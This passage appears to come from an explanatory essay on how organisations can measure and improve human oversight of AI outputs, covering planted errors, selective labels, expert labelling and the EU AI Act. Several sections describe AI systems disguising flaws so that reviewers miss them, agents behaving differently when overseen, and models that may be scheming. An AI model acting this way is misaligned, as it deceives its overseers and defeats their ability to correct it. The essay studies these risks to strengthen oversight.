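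Yin and colleagues propose planting errors instead. The organisation secretly makes the AI give a wrong answer on a small share of tasks, and pays the overseer a bonus for each one corrected. In the simple case above, planting errors in 5% of tasks and paying 10 for each correction produces an effort of 0.5. The average cost is 0.25 per task, however reliable the AI normally is.

This seems promising, but if the only actions are to approve and to block, and every planted case is flawed, an overseer can collect all the bonuses by blocking everything without reading it. The model rules this out by assuming that a person who makes no effort always accepts the AI's answer. To prevent it in practice, the organisation would also have to reward people for approving known sound cases. Planted flaws also raise the share of flawed changes that overseers see. If 1% of real changes are flawed and the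 organisation plants flaws in another 5%, about 6% of all changes are flawed, and the best policy for the mixture is to follow the AI. On the real changes, that policy loses 0.119 instead of 0.072.

### When the overseen system changes

All the policies above rely on error rates from past cases. Suppose a team learned its policy when 20% of changes were flawed, and then a better coding model reduced this to 1%. Overseers who kept blocking changes whenever they or the AI objected would lose 0.285 per change, nearly three times as much as if they had stopped reviewing, even though nobody's judgment had become worse.

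Changes in the kind of flaw are harder to notice. A model that earns rewards when overseers approve its work can improve its score by making fewer mistakes or by making mistakes they don't see. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 changes start out flawed, and that the AI reviewer or the overseer objects to 184 of these. Training then fixes half of the 184 and disguises the other half, so that neither the AI nor the overseer objects to them. (This is a deliberately extreme case.)

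| Per 1,000 changes | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed changes | 200 | 108 |
| Changes that draw an objection | 408 | 250 |
| Flaws among changes that draw no objection | 2.7% | 14.4% |
| Average loss if overseers keep the old policy | 0.384 | 1.33 |

The team's loss has more than tripled, though the team would probably think things had improved because there are fewer flaws and fewer objections. Every remaining flaw is in a change that looks fine. An ideal overseer who knew the new rates would reverse the old policy, approving the changes that drew objections and blocking the rest.

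A rule that requests human input only where it has been useful before would make this harder to discover. Tan and colleagues leave biases that arise from feedback loops or training incentives to future work. The earlier calculation, which suggested that reading unflagged changes was a waste of time, assumed that the AI's miss rate was known. One way to keep track of that rate is to thoroughly investigate a random sample of unflagged changes. In a sample of 50, investigators would find about seven flaws after training, compared with the one or two predicted from the old records. This works only if they can recognize a disguised flaw when they look closely, and sometimes nobody can observe the right answer.

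### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system too much.

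These rules don't apply yet, because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them from August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The stand-alone systems include those used in employment, education and migration, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

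Article 14 covers the overseer's available actions fairly well, but leaves most of the decision problem open:

| Part of the decision | What Article 14 provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| State | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights; anomalies and malfunctions | What counts as a flawed output in a particular job |
| Actions | Not using the system, overriding its output, stopping it | When to do each of these |
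| Signals | Output that people can interpret; an understanding of the system's limits | How accurate the signals must be |
| Prior | Nothing specific | How often the system is wrong |
| Payoffs | Measures in proportion to the risks | How bad a missed error is compared with a needless intervention |
| Attention | Nothing specific | How much time to spend on each case |

One article can't reasonably be expected to supply these numbers for everything from exam grading to border control, but somebody has to choose them for each system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations using high-risk AI must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but may organise their own resources. An organisation could appoint a qualified examiner, explain automation bias, provide a stop button and still allow only 15 seconds per answer.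 It is debatable whether that would count as the "necessary support".

The requirement about automation bias also doesn't specify how often people should follow the system, so it doesn't protect against the opposite mistake of overruling the system too often.

Article 14 implies something about payoffs in one case, remote biometric identification. An organisation may not act on a system's match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This is the confirmer's policy, which makes wrongful action less likely and missed matches more likely. It makes sense if acting on a false match is much worse than missing a true one, or if false matches are common. The requirement doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

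## How can judgments be scored when the right answer is not observed?

Even after an organisation has settled its payoffs, it needs a record of the signals, the overseer's judgment and the true state for each case to calculate any of the benchmarks. The method that Guo and colleagues use to estimate the marginal value of AI help needs the same data. Most workplaces can log the signals and judgments, but the true state is harder to get. When an overseer blocks an action, nobody sees whether it would have done harm. Other cases need an expert to supply the answer, and experts sometimes disagree.

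### Why two track records are not enough

Suppose a company has measured its reviewers on one set of code changes and its AI on another. In the code-review example, the AI misses 40 of every 200 flawed changes and the overseer's own reading misses 80. Those figures don't show how many flawed changes both would miss, which could be anywhere from none to 40. Separate measurements also don't show how many sound changes both would object to.

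At ten to one, a team that blocks whenever either one objects could lose anything from 0.16 to 0.64 per change. Following the AI alone loses 0.48, so the company can't tell whether its reviewers add anything. (The earlier figure of 0.384 for this team assumed that the two signals were independent given the state.)

Amin and colleagues cite a general result of this kind, which Peng and colleagues proved in 2025. Except under restrictive conditions, no method of combining two sets of calibrated predictions without joint data is guaranteed to do better than both. The company therefore needs cases that both the reviewers and the AI have judged, and someone has to find out the right answers to those cases.

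### When the decision hides the outcome

The *selective labels problem* arises when a decision determines which outcomes can be observed. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering it as a student while advising a company that made small loans. When the loan officers and the AI disagreed about an applicant, the repayment record showed who was right only if the officers had approved the loan. If they had refused it, there was no repayment record.

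Code review leaves the same gap, because a blocked change never runs and no one sees whether it would have broken anything. A team that tracks only the flaws that approved changes reveal in use will therefore miss its other kind of mistake, which is blocking changes that would have worked.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show that an experimenter can still measure the effect of AI advice by choosing at random which cases come with it. Suppose reviewers see the AI's flag on a random half of code changes, and follow it whenever they see it. The evaluator would find:

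| Per 1,000 changes | Without the AI's flag | With the flag | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved and flawed | 80 | 40 | −40 |
| Approved and sound | 640 | 720 | +80 |
| Blocked, state unknown | 280 | 240 | −40 |

Random assignment gives both groups the same share of sound changes, apart from chance. If reviewers with the flag approved 80 more sound changes, they must also have blocked 80 fewer. The help therefore saved 40 × 10 + 80 × 1 = 480 per 1,000 changes, or 0.48 per change. This is exactly the benefit calculated earlier with every state known, and nobody had to investigate a blocked change to find it. (The 2025 article prints one step of this argument with a sign reversed, but its theorem is correct.)

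The evaluator still can't tell how good either group is. Anywhere from none to all of the 280 changes blocked without the flag might be flawed, so that group's loss could be anything from 0.80 to 1.08.

The performance of the AI alone is also uncertain, because no group in the experiment leaves decisions to it. In the unaided group, following the AI would have saved 576 on the 128 changes that it flags and the reviewers approve. The AI would also approve 168 changes that the reviewers block. Following it on those changes would save another 168 if all are sound, or lose 1,680 if all are flawed. The AI alone could therefore be anywhere from 0.744 better per change than the reviewers to 1.104 worse.

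Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow such bounds by pooling both groups. In this example the upper and lower bounds meet, because the reviewers who follow the flag approve everything the AI would approve, so those outcomes are observed. The bounds stay further apart when people often overrule the AI.

### What the pretrial trial found

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to their own randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, a judge decides whether to release the defendant on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. In a random half of cases, the judge also saw the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

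The analysis covers 1,891 first-arrest cases. Judges' decisions differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when they hadn't seen it and 24.5% when they had, so they responded to the advice. But it made no detectable difference to their mistakes, either needless demands for bail or releases followed by a new arrest.

The formula alone would have demanded bail needlessly more often than the judges did, and there was no clear difference in the other kind of mistake. The same was true of Llama 3, a language model given the same information. For new crimes, the judges alone were clearly better than the formula if a needless demand for bail was at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that led to a new crime. Below that ratio, neither was clearly better. Accuracy treats the two mistakes as equally bad, so the article's statement that the formula is less accurate than the judges is somewhat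 too strong for new crimes. The statement is better supported for violent crimes. In an earlier version of the paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found the judges better whenever needless bail was at least 0.35 times as bad as a release that led to a violent crime.

The researchers also looked for the best rule for when to show judges the advice. Under this rule, judges would see the advice only for people who had fairly high scores for missing court and for new crimes, as well as a warning of violence. Even this rule would reduce mistakes by only about one percentage point.

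These are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of the method. The method also defines a correct decision by what the person would have done on a signature bond, so demanding bail from someone who would have committed a crime either way counts as correct, even though bail did not prevent the crime. And a formula with a handful of inputs is a poor proxy for an assistant that can point to a faulty line of code.

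### Using the method on overseers

The method requires that advice on one case doesn't affect decisions on others. Code reviewers who see an AI's flags on half of the changes they review may learn what to look for and do better on the other half, which would make the help seem less useful than it is. Whoever is under review also must not know which cases come with advice, because a coding agent that could tell when its reviewer had help might write different code.

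A more serious difficulty is that flaws in approved work may never be discovered. Suppose only half are discovered and the evaluator counts the other flawed work as sound. For reviewers who follow the AI's flag, the measured benefit falls from 0.48 to 0.26. The error is worse for confirmers, who block a change only when both they and the AI object. The AI's help raises their loss by 0.096 per change but would appear to lower it by 0.036, because they approve many more changes and half of the extra flaws go unnoticed. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) study imperfect outcome records in risk assessment tools in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*.

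### Finding mistakes without an experiment

Organisations that can't assign advice at random may still be able to detect bad judgment in their existing records. Rambachan (2024) derives a test for this in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*. A judge who seems to err may instead have different priorities from the researcher, or may have noticed something in court that isn't in the file, so the test is designed to find decisions that neither possibility explains.

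Suppose a company assigns code changes to reviewers at random. A lenient reviewer approves 98% of small changes, and 10% of those turn out to be flawed. The other 2% could be anywhere from all sound to all flawed, so between 9.8% and 11.8% of all small changes must be flawed.

A stricter reviewer approves only 60% of small changes, and again 10% of those are flawed, which is 6% of all small changes. Flawed changes among the 40% that this reviewer blocks can make up at most another 5.8% of all small changes, so at most 14.5% of the blocked ones are flawed. A rational reviewer approves changes below some threshold of risk and blocks those above it. If 30% of the large changes that the same reviewer approves prove flawed, the reviewer's decisions are not rational, because no single threshold fits both, however much the reviewer knows privately.

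The test doesn't require the researcher to know how bad each mistake is, so it can be used where nobody has written the payoffs down. But it requires some limit on what the missing outcomes could be, which in this example comes from the lenient reviewer. It also assumes that certain features of a case affect its risk but not the stakes. If a flaw in a small change were much worse than one in a large change, the stricter reviewer might be right. Rambachan shows that without both assumptions, some combination of preferences and private knowledge could explain almost any pattern of decisions.

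In a 2022 draft, Rambachan applied the test to New York City judges from 2008 to 2013 and estimated that at least 20% of them made systematic mistakes about who would fail to appear in court. These judges reacted too little to the difference between defendants with very low and very high predicted risk. Letting an algorithm decide only those extreme cases did at least as well as the judges, but letting it decide every case could be better or worse, depending on how detention was weighed against missed court dates.

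Passing the test is weak evidence of good judgment, because a reviewer who blocks changes for poor reasons can still pass if the limits on the missing outcomes are loose enough.

### Labels from experts

When an overseer approves a wrong answer, often nothing visible happens that would later reveal the mistake, so someone better qualified has to judge the output. The fact-checking and radiology experiments relied on expert panels for this reason.

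Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, recommend tasks that experts can judge easily and non-experts can't. Researchers can then test whether some form of help brings the non-experts' judgments closer to the experts'. This is the idea behind sandwiching, which can't test oversight of work that experts can't judge either.

Experts also make mistakes, and the effect on the scores depends on whether the AI makes the same ones. Suppose experts label 20 of the 200 flawed changes as sound, so that 98% of all their labels are right. If their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, the AI will have flagged 16 of those 20. But the experts and the AI may miss the same subtle flaws, especially if the experts used a similar AI to prepare the labels. In the worst case, the AI also missed all 20.

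| Labels | Loss without AI | Loss when following the AI | Apparent benefit | Apparent marginal value of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0.960 | 0.480 | 0.480 | 0.416 |
| 20 errors, unrelated to the AI's | 0.892 | 0.456 | 0.436 | 0.434 |
| 20 errors, all shared with the AI | 0.892 | 0.280 | 0.612 | 0.540 |

Unrelated errors change the results only slightly, but shared errors make the benefit look more than a quarter larger than it is, because the labels omit half of the flaws that the AI misses.

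Those labels also make the overseer's reading look unnecessary, although it catches some of the flaws that the labels leave out. Judged by the labels, changes that worry the overseer but not the AI have only a 7.1% chance of a flaw. That is below the 9.1% threshold for blocking, so the best policy appears to be to follow the AI and ignore the overseer's reading.

Errors in labels can also lower the AI's score unfairly. In the fact-checking data, some of the official answers turned out to be wrong or ambiguous. A model that is more accurate than the people who wrote the labels loses points when it correctly disagrees with them.

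Experts can reduce shared errors by labelling cases before they see the assistant's output and by using other methods, such as running the code. A company that can't do this for every case can do it for a random sample and use the results to correct the rest. In the example with shared errors, the labels show 20 flaws among the 760 changes that the AI passes. If experts thoroughly investigated 190 of these changes and found 10 flaws, the company would estimate 40 in total, which is the true number. The estimate would be rough, with a 95% interval from about 20 to 70.

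### Planted errors

Researchers can avoid needing labels by planting errors in some of the outputs. They then know that those outputs are flawed and can count how many the overseers catch with and without AI help.

Researchers who plant errors know less about the outputs they leave alone. If 20% of code changes are already flawed, the AI flags 24% of the untouched ones. A researcher who assumed these were all sound would count every flag as a false alarm, although two thirds of the flags are correct. Planted errors are therefore better for measuring how many flaws people catch than for measuring how often they object to sound work.

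Planted errors may also differ in kind from the ones AI systems make. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to make mistakes that people wouldn't, such as writing a test for scheming (the covert pursuit of a hidden objective) and naming the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model being tested. A person planting errors might never think of that. Training on human approval also tends to leave the errors that reviewers miss, as in the earlier example where training disguised half of the flaws. Overseers will therefore probably catch a smaller share of real errors than of planted ones. A low catch rate for planted errors is more informative, since overseers who miss crude planted errors will probably miss subtle real ones.

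Bowkis and colleagues suggest making the test harder by having one team prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, helped by agents, tries to find them. They also suggest using completed research whose results appeared after the model's training data ended. The answers are then known and nobody has to invent a flaw, but the test can include only questions that somebody managed to answer, and these may be easier to judge than questions that are still open.

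### Questions on which experts disagree

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute focus mainly on judgments for which no expert can supply a reliable answer. They consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research on making the next generation of AI safe. At each stage, somebody has to estimate the probability that the next model is scheming. A correct answer exists, but nobody can safely find it by releasing the model and watching what it does. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and experts may disagree about how much this evidence shows.

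One response is to break the judgment into smaller ones that people can check, as debate and several other proposals for scalable oversight do. Bowkis and colleagues object that some of the smaller judgments will be just as contestable. For example, an overseer might have to judge how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned small model is to whether a much larger one is scheming. If the overseer gets that wrong, every conclusion that rests on the experiment may be wrong too. Bowkis and colleagues grant that breaking up the problem is still useful if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody yet knows how often this is true of safety research.

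Overseers also have to combine the pieces into an overall judgment. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new model isn't scheming, but that all depend on the same unproven assumption. For example, suppose scheming and not scheming start out equally likely, and each paper's reassuring result had an 80% chance of appearing if the model isn't scheming and a 40% chance if it is. Treated as independent, ten such results reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case a scheming model would produce reassuring results just as often as one that isn't scheming. The probability of scheming is then about 9%, over 90 times as high, even though every paper reported its results correctly.

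This is the radiologists' mistake of treating shared evidence as independent, on a larger scale. Bowkis and colleagues think it will be worse when AI does the research, because agents with the same training are likely to share blind spots and can produce far more papers than people can compare. They don't measure how large the problem would be. Human researchers share assumptions too, and it is an open empirical question whether AI-written research would contain more undetected errors after review.

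Scoring overseers against the majority of experts measures how well they predict the experts, so the score is useful only as far as the experts are right. In the 19th century, physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether. Someone who gave the aether a 10% chance of existing would have received a quadratic loss of 0.81 when scored against a panel of leading physicists, but 0.01 when scored against the truth. Physicists eventually corrected their mistake through further experiments, but a company that wrongly concludes a dangerous model is safe may not get the chance to.

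Researchers can score the skill of combining evidence on questions that are eventually settled. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing AI agents on sets of related events whose outcomes are known, to see whether the agents account for the connections between them. The same test would work for assisted overseers, who could state probabilities for researchers to grade with a proper scoring rule. But good results would help only if the skill carried over to judgments about scheming, and nobody can check that directly without the right answers to those judgments.
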